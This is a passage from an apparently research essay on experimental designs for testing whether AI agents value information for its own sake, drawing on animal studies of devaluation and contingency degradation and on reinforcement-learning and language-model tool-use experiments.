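Some agents also rescale their rewards. If an agent judges every amount relative to the largest one in the trial, a prize of 100 with a fee of 4.4 looks the same to it as a prize of 10 with a fee of 0.44, so its fixed taste for information would seem to grow tenfold with the prize. Adding a guaranteed payment of 100 to every trial would keep the largest amount roughly constant. Other training systems cut off rewards above some limit, which could stop the mistaken agent's price from rising. The price the agent pays for the useful fact would reveal such a limit,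 because without one it should rise from about 3 to about 30.

### Paying with effort

Animals don't understand prices, so experimenters often make them work for rewards. In a progressive ratio schedule, the number of responses needed for each reward rises from trial to trial, for example 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The break point, where the animal gives up, serves as a measure of motivation. In another method, the animal chooses between a small reward that is easy to reach and a larger one behind a barrier. The experimenter raises the barrier or shrinks the larger reward until the animal switches to the small one, which gives an indifference point.

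*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* (Goh, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people would exert physical effort for information they could not use. Twenty-six young adults saw some of the nine cards that would decide a lottery worth 10 cents. They could squeeze a force gauge to see the remaining cards early, although the result was already fixed. The required effort had six levels, each a proportion of the person's maximum force. Participants chose to see the cards early less often as the required effort rose.

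The same people also squeezed the gauge for money, choosing between 1 cent for minimal effort and 2 to 10 cents for the same effort or more. This separate task shows how much each person dislikes effort, which the choices about information could not show by themselves. In one version of the model that Goh and colleagues tested, an option has the value

V = R − k_e × E² + k_i × I

where *R* is the expected money, *E* is the effort and *I* is the information gain. The money task sets k_e, each person's dislike of effort, and the purchases of information then reveal k_i, which plays the same role as λ. Goh and colleagues compared 21 models. The best one also allowed people to differ in how they judged uncertainty and in how much they preferred good news.

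The lesson for artificial agents is to use a task that doesn't involve information to measure how much the agent values what it gives up. Effort matters to a network only if it reduces reward, for instance because later rewards count for less. Suppose each step multiplies all later reward by 0.99, and the agent has to walk some way to read the fact before it opens a box. With a free choice, walking up to 35 steps for a certain 10 is better than taking an average of 7 now. With a locked choice, an agent that values information correctly and only for its use should not walk at all. An agent with λ = 0.5 would walk 6 steps, and so would the agent that believes it has a 15% chance of using the fact.

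When the agent must wait for the information instead of paying a flat fee, raising the prize to 100 has the opposite effect. The mistaken agent still walks 6 steps, because the value it expects and the loss from waiting have both grown tenfold. The agent with a fixed λ no longer walks at all, because a single step now loses it about 0.70 and the fact is still worth only 0.44 to it. The stakes control therefore works with either a flat fee or a delay, but an experimenter who forgot that delay reduces the prize by a proportion would draw the wrong conclusion about both agents.

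### Helping across a desert

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to trained agents in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, though they studied helping, not information-seeking. They argue that as helping requires giving up more, someone who helps for its own sake should be slower to stop than someone who helps for another reason.

Two agents gather fruit in a small grid world. The tall agent can reach every plant and eat any fruit, but can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To make helping more of a sacrifice, they put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow. The tall agent can't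 eat while it crosses, so it gives up more eating time when the desert is wider.

The tall agent's reward included a concern for its partner:

r′ = r − w × max(own recent reward − partner's recent reward, 0)

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with w set at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in deserts of size 0 and every odd size from 1 to 15. They tested the agents on even sizes from 0 to 20, so every size except 0 was new, and those above 15 were larger than any in training. The agents' weights no longer changed during the tests, but the agents had a memory and could adapt to each desert.

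As the desert widened, the agent with w = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with w = 0.5, and the agent with w = 0.25 stopped helping altogether. Mao and colleagues in effect ran a price test on three reference agents with known motives, and the test ranked them correctly. With one agent per setting, some of the difference could be due to chance. A desert of any size also separates the two kinds of fruit, which otherwise grow side by side, so adding even a small one changes the layout as well as the price.

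Mao and colleagues proposed two conditions for concluding that one agent behaves more morally than another: it must be less sensitive to cost when helping, and still sensitive to cost in morally neutral behavior. They tested only the first. Because an agent that kept helping across a wide desert may have been inflexible about everything, they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also think the tall agents would probably still fetch fruit if the short agent were absent.

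A version of the environment is publicly available in Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent tests, and it would not be hard to adapt to test information-seeking. The tall agent might walk to a lookout, at distances from 0 to 20, to learn which patch holds more fruit. In some trials it would have no choice of patch left to make, so the lookout would be useless. For the neutral comparison, a piece of fruit would lie at the same distances. If the agent gives up on distant fruit but still visits a useless lookout equally far away, general insensitivity to distance can't explain the visits.

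### Does a price in a prompt cost the model anything?

More recent experiments state the price of information in a language model's prompt. When a network in training gives up more reward for information than the information earns back, its total reward falls and the training algorithm adjusts it. A language model with frozen weights loses nothing when it runs a search priced at $50 in its prompt. If it searches less, it may be because it interprets the price as an instruction to economise.

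In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models keep to stated prices. A model had 500 questions and a total budget of $10,000, and the price per web search varied between $0 and $10,000. One version of the prompt stated how many searches the model could still afford. The other gave the price, the budget and the number of searches so far, so the model had to calculate how many it could still afford.

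When the models were told how many searches they had left, most searched less as the price rose but still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit, while Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B barely responded to the price. Gemma3-27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even at prices above $50, when the budget covered fewer than 200 searches. When the models had to calculate the remaining number of searches themselves, all of them failed to control their spending.

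These results measure how well a model keeps to a budget, not how much it values a search. Unspent money had no use, so the best plan was to spend it all on the questions where searching would help most. An agent that valued searches only for their use could buy them as readily at $20 as at $1, because the budget still covers all 500 questions at $20.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a hard limit on the number of tool calls instead of a price. With a limit of 10 searches and 10 page visits, showing Gemini-2.5-Pro how much of its budget remained raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.3% to 12.8%. The model also made slightly more calls, so showing an agent its budget does not necessarily lead it to make fewer calls. A generous limit hardly acts as a price, since only 0.8% of the questions needed more than a budget of 50 per run.

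A tight limit, though, can force a model to give something up to get information. Suppose it has ten questions to answer and only five searches, and can also look up a fact irrelevant to all of them. Each useless lookup then uses up a search that could have improved an answer. Wu and colleagues' method can be used to estimate this loss. They ran every question without the tool and again with the tool compulsory, and compared the scores. On questions about people, places and other entities, searching raised GPT-OSS-120B's average score from 0.61 to 0.76, so giving up a typical search would lower its score on a question by about 0.15. Allowing more searches would reduce the loss, and with enough of them a useless lookup wouldn't lower the model's scores at all.

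The same comparison shows that when tool calls carry no penalty, making one is weak evidence of what an agent values. GPT-5.5 got 99% of a set of multiplication problems right without a calculator, and still used one on 66% of them without lowering its score. On word problems with large numbers, Llama3.2-3B's accuracy was 18% without the calculator and 2% when it had the choice, and it chose the calculator 97% of the time. It can't have been judging the tool's usefulness correctly. But a small model that can't work its calculator probably can't tell that the calculator is hurting its accuracy either, so a mistaken expectation that the tool will help, or a habit of calling tools, is a more natural explanation than valuing the calculator's output for its own sake.

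Experimenters also need to know which part of the agent decides whether to buy information. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides how many tools an agent receives by weighing their expected value against their cost. If an agent had such a controller, a sensible response to price would be evidence about the controller, not the language model.

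### Models that know the price but not the odds

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) lowers the agent's score when it gathers information. Its simplest task is similar to the two-box task. One of three boxes holds a prize of 1, and the agent can either commit to a box or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a stated factor γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to commit as soon as the probability that one box holds the prize is greater than γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

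Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 23% of 100 games when it knew γ but not the odds for each box, and in 94% when the prompt included the odds. Nobody can work out the value of a check without knowing the odds, so the low score doesn't show that the model ignores prices. Its success with the odds shows that it can weigh a price against the value of information. It needed to reason at length to do this. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games even when it knew the odds.

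The model responded less well to the discount on real questions, which don't come with odds. Ding and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions about obscure facts, and one chance to retrieve a document at a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Without reasoning, it retrieved 97.7% of the time and almost ignored the discount. With reasoning, it retrieved 61.4% of the time but adjusted only weakly to the discount. Ding and colleagues found that it tended to answer if it had a plausible candidate and to retrieve otherwise. When they also told it how likely it was to be right without help, its retrieval followed the discount much more closely.

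They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a task where the penalties actually reduced the reward. The agent had to read a data file in an unknown format. It could test one detail of the format at a time, or run code based on a guess. Each test multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 1, and each code run multiplied it by that factor raised to the power 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. For example, if a test leaves 64% of the reward, running code leaves 80% when the power is 0.5 and 17% when it is 4.

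Training reduced the number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task and raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. But the trained agent always tested before running code, even when running code carried the smaller penalty, as an agent that asks on a cue would. The untrained model also always tested first until Ding and colleagues gave it estimated odds for each format. It then sometimes ran code first, and did so less often as the penalty for running code increased.

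This is the most relevant result here for agents trained on task reward, because it shows that such training can leave an agent insensitive to the price of information even when the price is deducted from its reward. The untrained model's response to the odds suggests that it tested first because it couldn't judge how likely a guess was to succeed. The trained agent may have had the same problem, so the result doesn't suggest that it values information for its own sake. An experimenter should measure the price curve twice, once with the odds stated and once without. An agent that values information for its own sake should still seek the fact when it knows the odds, as long as the fact carries the same number of bits.

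### Preferences that do not raise effort

One could also ask a language model what it would give up for a piece of information. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a 2026 post about an experiment on seven models, gives a reason to doubt the answers. When models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, their choices are consistent enough to place the outcomes on a scale of preference, where saving more lives ranks above saving fewer, for example. The experiment tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

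In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), each model wrote a competition entry, such as an essay on bike lanes, and learned that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the entries. On four writing tasks, no model wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people brought no improvement over a prompt with nothing at stake. The paper calls this a utility-behavior gap.

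A plain instruction to try harder improved the entries on all four tasks, so the models could have done better. Similar encouragement had no effect on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models seem to do their best by default. An experimenter who used those tests would therefore see no extra effort for information, even from a model that valued it.

One reader suggested in the replies to the post that the models could tell the competition was fake. The author answered that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the entries worse, and that the models' reasoning seldom showed suspicion. The first point is only partly convincing, because a model trained to avoid harm might react to a mention of bioweapons even in a story it took to be fiction. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same experiment. The author agreed that a human comparison would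 be useful but had not been able to run one, so it is unclear how large an effect to expect from someone who does care about the outcome.

A third reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behavior. The paper tests whether models' reports of their own motivation match their choices, effort and performance. The author replied that the two studies vary different things. A model that reports liking a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well, whereas the competition kept the task the same and changed only what the model would achieve by winning. Similarly, a model may say it is eager to look something up because it is good at looking things up.

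The competition would also work with information as the prize. A winning entry would earn the model a fact it needs for a later task, an equally long fact it cannot use, or nothing. If the useful fact improves the writing and the useless one does not, the model is working for information because it is useful. If neither fact improves the writing, the result is uninformative, because the method has failed to detect even a motive the model has good reason to have. Better writing for the useless fact would be more surprising, but it would not show how much the model would give up for that fact, because a frozen model loses nothing by trying harder.

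## Making the reward or the information worthless

An agent that asks questions only to win a prize should stop asking once the prize is worthless to it. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and they use it to find out whether an animal acts to obtain a particular outcome or out of habit. With one addition, the test can also distinguish habit from valuing information for its own sake.

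### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, the first group pressed less than the control group.

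Both groups had learned to avoid a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. So the rats had been pressing at least partly to get that particular food.

The test provides no food because a rat that pressed purely from habit could otherwise discover that pressing now produced something unpleasant, and stop for that reason. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to their sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while no food came, but pressed less when pressing produced pellets again.

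Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its value. The usual explanation is that, after enough practice, seeing the lever triggers the press regardless of the outcome. However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that animal studies have not always replicated this effect of longer training, and it found no such effect in people. An experimenter can save copies of a neural network at several stages of training and test each one to see whether and when asking becomes habitual.

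### A worthless prize and a known answer

In the two-box task with a free choice, the experimenter can make two changes, one at a time:

1. Make the prize worthless. It is still in one of the boxes, and the agent can still pay to learn which.
2. Keep the prize valuable but supply the answer in advance. The agent learns for free where the prize is, the answer stays in view, and the experimenter offers to sell it the same answer.

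At a price of 0.25, agents with different motives should respond as follows:

| Motive for asking | Usual offer | Prize worthless | Answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental valuation | buys | refuses | refuses |
| Mistaken expectation of use | buys | refuses | refuses |
| Terminal valuation, λ = 0.5 | buys | buys | refuses |
| Habitual asking | buys | buys | buys |

The mistaken agent overestimates how much the fact will help it win the prize, so it stops seeking the fact when the prize is not worth winning. The terminal agent continues, because learning the prize's location still gives it 0.88 bits of information. If it already has the answer, however, it learns nothing from getting it again.

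If the experimenter only makes the prize worthless, an agent might keep buying information because it has a taste for it or out of habit. Supplying only the answer doesn't separate agents with a taste for information from instrumental agents, because both stop buying. Even with both changes, the experimenter can't tell whether an agent that expects to use the information is correct or mistaken. That still requires offering useless information, as in locked trials.

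The prize has to lose its value without disappearing, because if both boxes were empty there would be nothing to learn. It also shouldn't become harmful, as the food did for the rats. Suppose the agent must open a box and the prize now takes away 10. Without the fact, the agent would open the right-hand box and lose 3 on average. With the fact, it would always open the empty box and lose nothing. The fact would be worth 3 again, so an instrumental agent would be right to buy it.

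Supplying the answer works only if the agent trusts it. An agent that thinks the free answer is wrong 5% of the time, but trusts the paid one, would value the paid one at 0.50 on average. The free answer should therefore come from the same source and in the same form as the answers the agent bought in training. The experimenter can also supply the answer and make the reward worthless at the same time. Doubts about the answer then have no practical importance, and an agent with λ = 0.5 and the same 5% doubt would pay only about 0.13 to settle them. An agent that still buys at 0.25 is very probably asking out of habit. Some trials should begin with an irrelevant message of the same length, in case any message before the offer makes the agent less likely to buy.

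An agent may value information for its own sake but value it more when the stakes are higher, as in Bennett and colleagues' penalty model. Such an agent would also stop seeking information when the prize becomes worthless, so stopping is evidence only against valuing information for its own sake regardless of the prize.

### Why the agent needs two kinds of reward

The most serious trap is to let the agent pay in the same reward that has lost its value. Let *w* be the fraction of its value that this reward keeps. The price then shrinks along with the prize, and the agent buys when

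w × VoI + λ × bits > w × price

For an agent with λ = 0, *w* cancels out as long as it is above zero. The agent will buy a fact worth 3 at a price of 1 whether the reward keeps all its value or a hundredth of it. When *w* reaches zero, asking is free and gains the agent nothing, so it may or may not ask. Continued asking therefore doesn't show that the agent values information for its own sake.

The rats paid in effort, which the illness did not devalue. An artificial agent needs an equivalent. For example, the prize could be 10 blue tokens, and the agent could pay for information in green tokens, which it otherwise keeps. If only the blue tokens lose value, the agent buys when

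w × VoI + λ × bits > price

With λ = 0 and a price of 1, the agent stops buying information when *w* falls below a third. At *w* = 0, it refuses to buy at any price above zero. The price must still be low enough that an agent with a modest taste for information would buy, such as 0.25 for an agent with λ = 0.5.

Both kinds of token must count towards the agent's reward in training, and their values should vary separately so the agent learns that one can change without the other. Training can include trials in which the blue tokens are worthless, but these trials, like locked trials, should not offer information.

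The agent must also understand that the fact won't help it earn green tokens. If it thinks the fact might help, it will keep buying when the blue tokens become worthless, and will mistakenly appear to value information for its own sake. Showing the agent in advance how many green tokens it will have if it buys, and how many if it doesn't, makes this mistake less likely.

### How the agent learns that the prize is worthless

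A network with frozen weights can respond to the devaluation only if its inputs carry information about it. The simplest way to provide this is an input that gives the current value of each kind of token. The agent has to train with this input on a range of values, or it will not learn to use it.

*Adaptive World Models* (2024) illustrates the benefit of such a channel. It tested Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, on simulated robots whose target speed changed between episodes. The plain agent struggled when the speed changed, but versions that took the current task into account adapted.

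With a value input, though, an agent could learn to buy whenever the number for blue tokens is high and refuse whenever it is low, without comparing the fact's value with its price. It would pass the devaluation test by responding to a cue. Changing the odds as well as the token value would help expose this habit. If the left box holds the prize with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7, an agent that weighs value against price should buy only at a much higher token value.

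An agent with memory can learn from experience that blue tokens are now worthless. The experimenter gives it the tokens directly, without boxes or offers, and it sees that its total reward does not rise. Wiping its memory before each test trial would erase this experience, so the experimenter should save a copy of the agent's internal state after the devaluation and start every test trial from that copy. The agent should not see its reward during the test, for the same reason that the rats received no food.

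The agent's experience has to include the changed outcome. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer, failed to discover a new shortcut because its model still predicted that lava would harm it. The old, longer route still worked, so the agent kept taking it and its model never changed.

An agent can respond to the devaluation only if it has some way to learn of it. For a language model, this can be an instruction. Without any such signal, the agent receives the same observations before and after the devaluation, so it behaves the same way whatever its motive. Even a perfect agent that valued information only for its use would keep buying it. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues point out that in tests of goals in general, an agent that has the goal may still fail consistently because its abilities are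 limited.

### Checking that the devaluation worked

Incomplete devaluation can make an instrumental agent look habitual, and this may have misled researchers who study people. In several experiments, participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Most kept pressing for that snack after only one day of training, and some researchers concluded that the task produces habits very quickly.

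*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these people still wanted the food, because they knew nobody would make them eat it at once and they could save what they earned for later. Eating one food to excess can also reduce appetite for the other, which makes the comparison between them less useful.

The researchers therefore replaced the food with money and changed one outcome from a gain to a loss. Far fewer of the 107 participants analysed now showed habit-like behavior, and three days of training produced no more of it than one day. It was more common among people for whom the devaluation had been less effective, or who had misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies, they found a similar link between habit-like behavior and less effective devaluation. Most of the apparent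 habits seem to have been attempts to get something the participants still wanted.

The same error is easy to make in the two-box task. If the prize's value to the agent falls from 10 to 1, the fact is still worth 0.3, and an instrumental agent will pay 0.25 for it. The experimenter can check the prize's value by offering the agent a choice between a guaranteed prize and 0.1 of a green token. If the agent takes the green token, it values the prize at less than 0.1 and the fact at less than 0.03. The experimenter should check each agent separately, because an average over many agents can hide a few for which the prize still has value. The experimenter should also confirm that the agent still prefers more green tokens to fewer.

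Asking poses another difficulty because it comes early in a chain of actions. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. They made some of the rats ill right after a session with the sugar and the others six hours later, too late to create an aversion. In a test without sugar, the rats with an aversion performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

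In another experiment, all the rats became ill right after the session, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water. The researchers conclude that an action far from the reward changes only after the animal experiences the reward's new value, while an action close to the reward can change sooner.

An artificial agent might similarly stop opening boxes for a worthless prize while still paying to learn where the prize is. This could happen because the change in value has not yet affected the earlier action, even if the agent doesn't value information for its own sake. Such a delay is plausible in a network that learns about the devaluation through further training, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms pass a change in value back one step at a time. Giving the agent more experience of the worthless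 prize, away from the boxes, should reduce the delay. If the agent still pays for the information however much of this experience it has had, a delay becomes a less likely explanation.

### Passing the test without planning

An agent can stop asking at the right moment without working out what the information does for it. One way is to use a successor representation, which stores predictions about future states separately from the rewards in those states. In the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, it is

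M(s, s̃) = E[Σ_t γ^t 1(s_{t+1} = s̃) | s_0 = s]

This is the number of times the agent expects to visit state s̃ after starting in state *s*, with later visits discounted by γ. The term 1(·) equals 1 when the agent is in s̃ and 0 otherwise. To find the value of *s*, the agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by that state's current reward and adds up the results.

In the two-box task, ignoring discounting, such an agent might have stored the predictions that it will reach the prize 1.0 times per trial if it buys the fact and 0.7 times if it doesn't. With a prize of 10 and a price of 1, buying is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and not buying is worth 7. When the prize drops to zero, buying is worth −1 and not buying is worth 0. The agent stops buying at once, because it only has to multiply its two stored predictions by the new reward.

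Now suppose the prize is still worth 10, but the experimenter locks the choice on the left box, and the agent has never encountered a lock. Its stored predictions are still 1.0 and 0.7, although both should now be 0.7. It will keep paying 1 for useless information until it learns new predictions. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general weakness of successor representations, which respond quickly when rewards change but slowly when the consequences of actions change.

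The devaluation test correctly shows that this agent values information only for its use. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent understands why the information is useful, because in the locked trial it wrongly expects the information to be useful. A better test of that understanding is contingency degradation, which weakens the link between asking and its result while the prize keeps its value.

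### Local Change Adaptation

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a devaluation test of their own, though they designed it to measure planning and not motive. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) in *The LoCA Regret*, drawing on experiments with humans and animals. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and the test has three phases:

1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2. The agent trains across the whole environment and learns to head for T1 from most places.
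2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode in a small zone around T1 and can't leave it.
3. The agent can again start anywhere. T2 is now the better goal from most places.

In the second phase, the agent experiences the lower reward but can't practise the route to either goal, much as a rat can taste spoiled food away from the lever. An ideal planner should head for T2 from the start of the third phase. The researchers paused training at regular intervals to measure how often the agent reached T2. Their score, the LoCA regret, adds up the agent's shortfall during training, so a perfect score is zero.

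In a small grid world, the results were:

| Method | LoCA regret (thousands of training steps) |
|---|---|
| Learns a model and updates the value of every state | 0 |
| Learns a model but updates only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| Sarsa(0.95), which learns values without a model | 14.9 |
| Q-learning, which also learns values without a model | 39.5 |

The best method still had zero regret at a tenth of its original learning rate, so the test doesn't penalise an agent merely for learning slowly. MuZero, a planning system that had performed extremely well on Atari games, did not reach zero regret even in a simple task of driving a cart up a hill. Its lowest regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with about 7,300 for a version of Sarsa.

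Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified LoCA into a pass-or-fail test. DreamerV2 failed, as did PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model. Both failed because of the stored experience they learned from. If the agents kept their old data, they continued to learn from it that T1 was valuable. If the researchers deleted the old data at the start of the second phase, the agents learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

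Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by deleting old data only from the neighbourhood of new data. Both agents then passed. With all its old data, DreamerV2 had estimated the reward at T1 as about 2.5 instead of the true 1, so T1 still looked better than T2. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got the same kind of agents to adapt by dividing the environment among separate models and updating only the ones affected by the change. They also proposed harder versions of LoCA with noisy rewards, one of which also makes the ground around T1 slippery.

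When an agent has to learn through further training that a reward has lost its value, its persistence can reveal little about its motive. DreamerV2 kept pursuing T1 only because its estimate of the reward was outdated, and changing how its data was stored was enough to correct this. An agent that keeps asking for information after its reward becomes worthless may have the same problem, so the experimenter should rule out outdated estimates before suspecting that the agent acts from habit or values information for its own sake.

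Wan and colleagues also found that an agent can abandon its old goal for the wrong reason. In a grid world, two planning methods stopped going directly to T1 but did not go to T2. They mostly moved back and forth for no reward, and earned less than Sarsa, which kept going to T1. An agent that stops asking for information after a devaluation may likewise have stopped behaving sensibly in general. This is unlikely if it still buys useful facts about a prize of green tokens.

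### Devaluation in language models

No published test appears to make an outcome worthless to a language-model agent and then measure whether the agent still seeks information about it. The closest experiments change a model's goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, language-model agents managed share portfolios with goals such as maximising profit or minimising emissions, and some runs switched the goal partway through. At the end, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. In runs with only a goal switch, agents that named a drifted goal almost always named a mixture of the two goals. GPT-4o mini was the only model in those runs that ever named the competing goal alone.

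An instruction that blue tokens no longer count could also fail to remove all the value a model attaches to them. The model would then have a practical reason to keep paying to learn where they are. Asking the model whether the tokens matter is not enough, because its answer may not match its choices. A better check is to offer it a choice between a guaranteed blue prize and a small amount of green, ideally in a separate conversation that starts with the same instruction.

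Tokens with no meaning outside the experiment are also safer rewards than correct answers. Suppose a search agent learns that it will earn no points for geography questions, but it keeps paying to look up the answers. Its earlier training probably rewarded it for being accurate and helpful, so it may still value correct answers that earn no points. The searches would then be instrumental, because the experimenter would have devalued only the points. For similar reasons, the prompt should make opening a box optional and not describe finding the prize as the model's task.

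Habits may also be hard to detect in a model that has time to reason. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe earlier work in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond quickly but adjusted to the devaluation when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found that extra training strengthened habits in people, both in a maze task with several stages and in a version reduced to its final stage. A rough equivalent for a language model is to run the devaluation test with and without extended reasoning. If the model buys the location of a worthless prize only when it cannot reason first, telling it the location before offering to sell it the same information, again without reasoning, would help show whether it bought from habit. If it then refuses, a simple habit of accepting offers is unlikely, but the model may have failed to take in that the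 blue tokens were worthless. The choice between blue and green tokens therefore needs to be repeated without reasoning too.

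## Breaking the links between asking, knowing and reward

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. Contingency degradation leaves its worth alone and changes whether the agent's action makes any difference to getting it. Psychologists measure that difference as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses ΔP to predict that an agent acting to get the outcome should stop when free outcomes lower ΔP.

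Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. In earlier work, the probability of a reward could depend on how fast the animal responded. Hammond avoided this by setting two probabilities for every second, one for water if the rat pressed and one for water if it did not. ΔP is the first probability minus the second. All the rats began with a high positive ΔP and then moved to a lower, zero or negative one, and they pressed less when ΔP fell. At a ΔP of zero, a press still produced water as often as before, so the drop was not simply extinction, the decline of a response that no longer brings a reward.

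*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives a typical schedule. The first press in each second had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a food pellet. Each second without a press had the same chance of producing a free one, so ΔP was 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

Free food also makes an animal less hungry, which alone could reduce pressing. *Controlling one's world* controls for this in primates with sessions in which the free juice differs from the juice the animal is working for. In an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla, described by Blaisdell (2017) in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When one food also came free, the rats did less of the action that earned it and just as much of the other.

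### When the answer arrives anyway

Asking for information makes the agent more likely to know the answer, and knowing the answer makes it more likely to earn the reward. An experimenter can break either of these links and leave the other intact.

Suppose that in the two-box task, an agent that pays to ask where the prize is gets an answer 90% of the time, and an agent that does not ask gets one 10% of the time. For the link from asking to knowing, ΔP is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the experimenter then gives the answer in 90% of trials whether or not the agent asks, ΔP falls to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The answer is as useful as before, but asking no longer makes the agent more likely to get it.

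An agent that understands the arrangement should buy when

ΔP × (VoI + λ × bits) > price

When the agent could choose either box, asking was worth 2.40 to an instrumental agent and about 2.75 to one with λ = 0.5. Now it is worth nothing to either. An agent that wants the answer for any reason, even a mistaken one, should stop paying to ask. A habitual asker continues, and so does an agent that values the exchange of question and answer in itself, although the latter should stop if the price is high enough.

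Here the agent has to decide whether to ask before any answer arrives, whereas an answer supplied in advance is already in view when the agent receives the offer. The agent must therefore know what will happen if it doesn't ask. An agent with a successor representation would keep asking at first, as it does when it first encounters a lock, because its stored predictions are out of date.

The experimenter should decide before each trial whether an answer will arrive, and deliver or withhold it regardless of what the agent does. If free answers instead arrive 90% of the time on top of the answers the agent pays for, an agent that asks will get at least one answer 99% of the time. ΔP is then 0.09, asking is worth 0.27, and an instrumental agent is right to go on paying 0.25. Free answers should also arrive at the same moment as paid ones, or the agent may be paying to know sooner.

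Some agents may ask less just because extra messages distract them. A good control is to deliver free answers about the irrelevant blue boxes at the same rate. These should not reduce purchases of answers about the red boxes.

An experimenter can also weaken the link in steps. In *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits*, people pressed a button that paid on 60% of trials. The experimenters added free rewards, first on 30% of trials and later at the same rate as the earned ones. They then restored the original arrangement and repeated the sequence. If an agent pays 1.50 to learn the prize's location, raising the rate of free answers from 10% to 50% halves the value of asking, from 2.40 to 1.20. That is less than the price, so an instrumental agent should already stop buying. If it starts again once the original rate returns, it could still ask and had not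 stopped through loss of that ability.

Animal experiments have also separated a signal from the action that produced it. In *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, mice had to press a lever 44 times for each sucrose reward, and a cue appeared at stages along the way. Later, a timer presented the cue at about the same average rate as before, while sucrose still took 44 presses. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that animals respond less when such cues no longer depend on what they do. A cue that marks progress towards food is very different from an answer to a question, but the schedule shows how to disconnect a signal from an action without changing the final reward.

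### True answers that cannot help

The link from knowing to reward has its own ΔP. When an agent can choose freely, it always wins the prize if it knows where the prize is, and wins 70% of the time if it doesn't. ΔP is therefore 0.3, and multiplying it by the prize of 10 gives the VoI of 3.

Locking the choice on the left box makes the difference 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and paying out the prize whichever box the agent opens makes it 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. Guaranteeing the prize is closer to Hammond's design, because an agent that asks still wins as often as before. Locking the choice lowers that agent's winnings from 10 to 7, so it might ask less simply because the task is less rewarding.

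The two versions also treat one kind of agent differently. Under a lock, the prize's location still tells the agent what it is about to win. With a guaranteed prize, the agent already knows that, so an agent that values only news about its own reward has nothing to pay for. At a price of 0.25, and once they have learned what changed, agents should respond as follows:

| Agent | Answer arrives anyway | Choice locked | Prize guaranteed |
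|---|---|---|---|
| Values information only for its use | stops | stops | stops |
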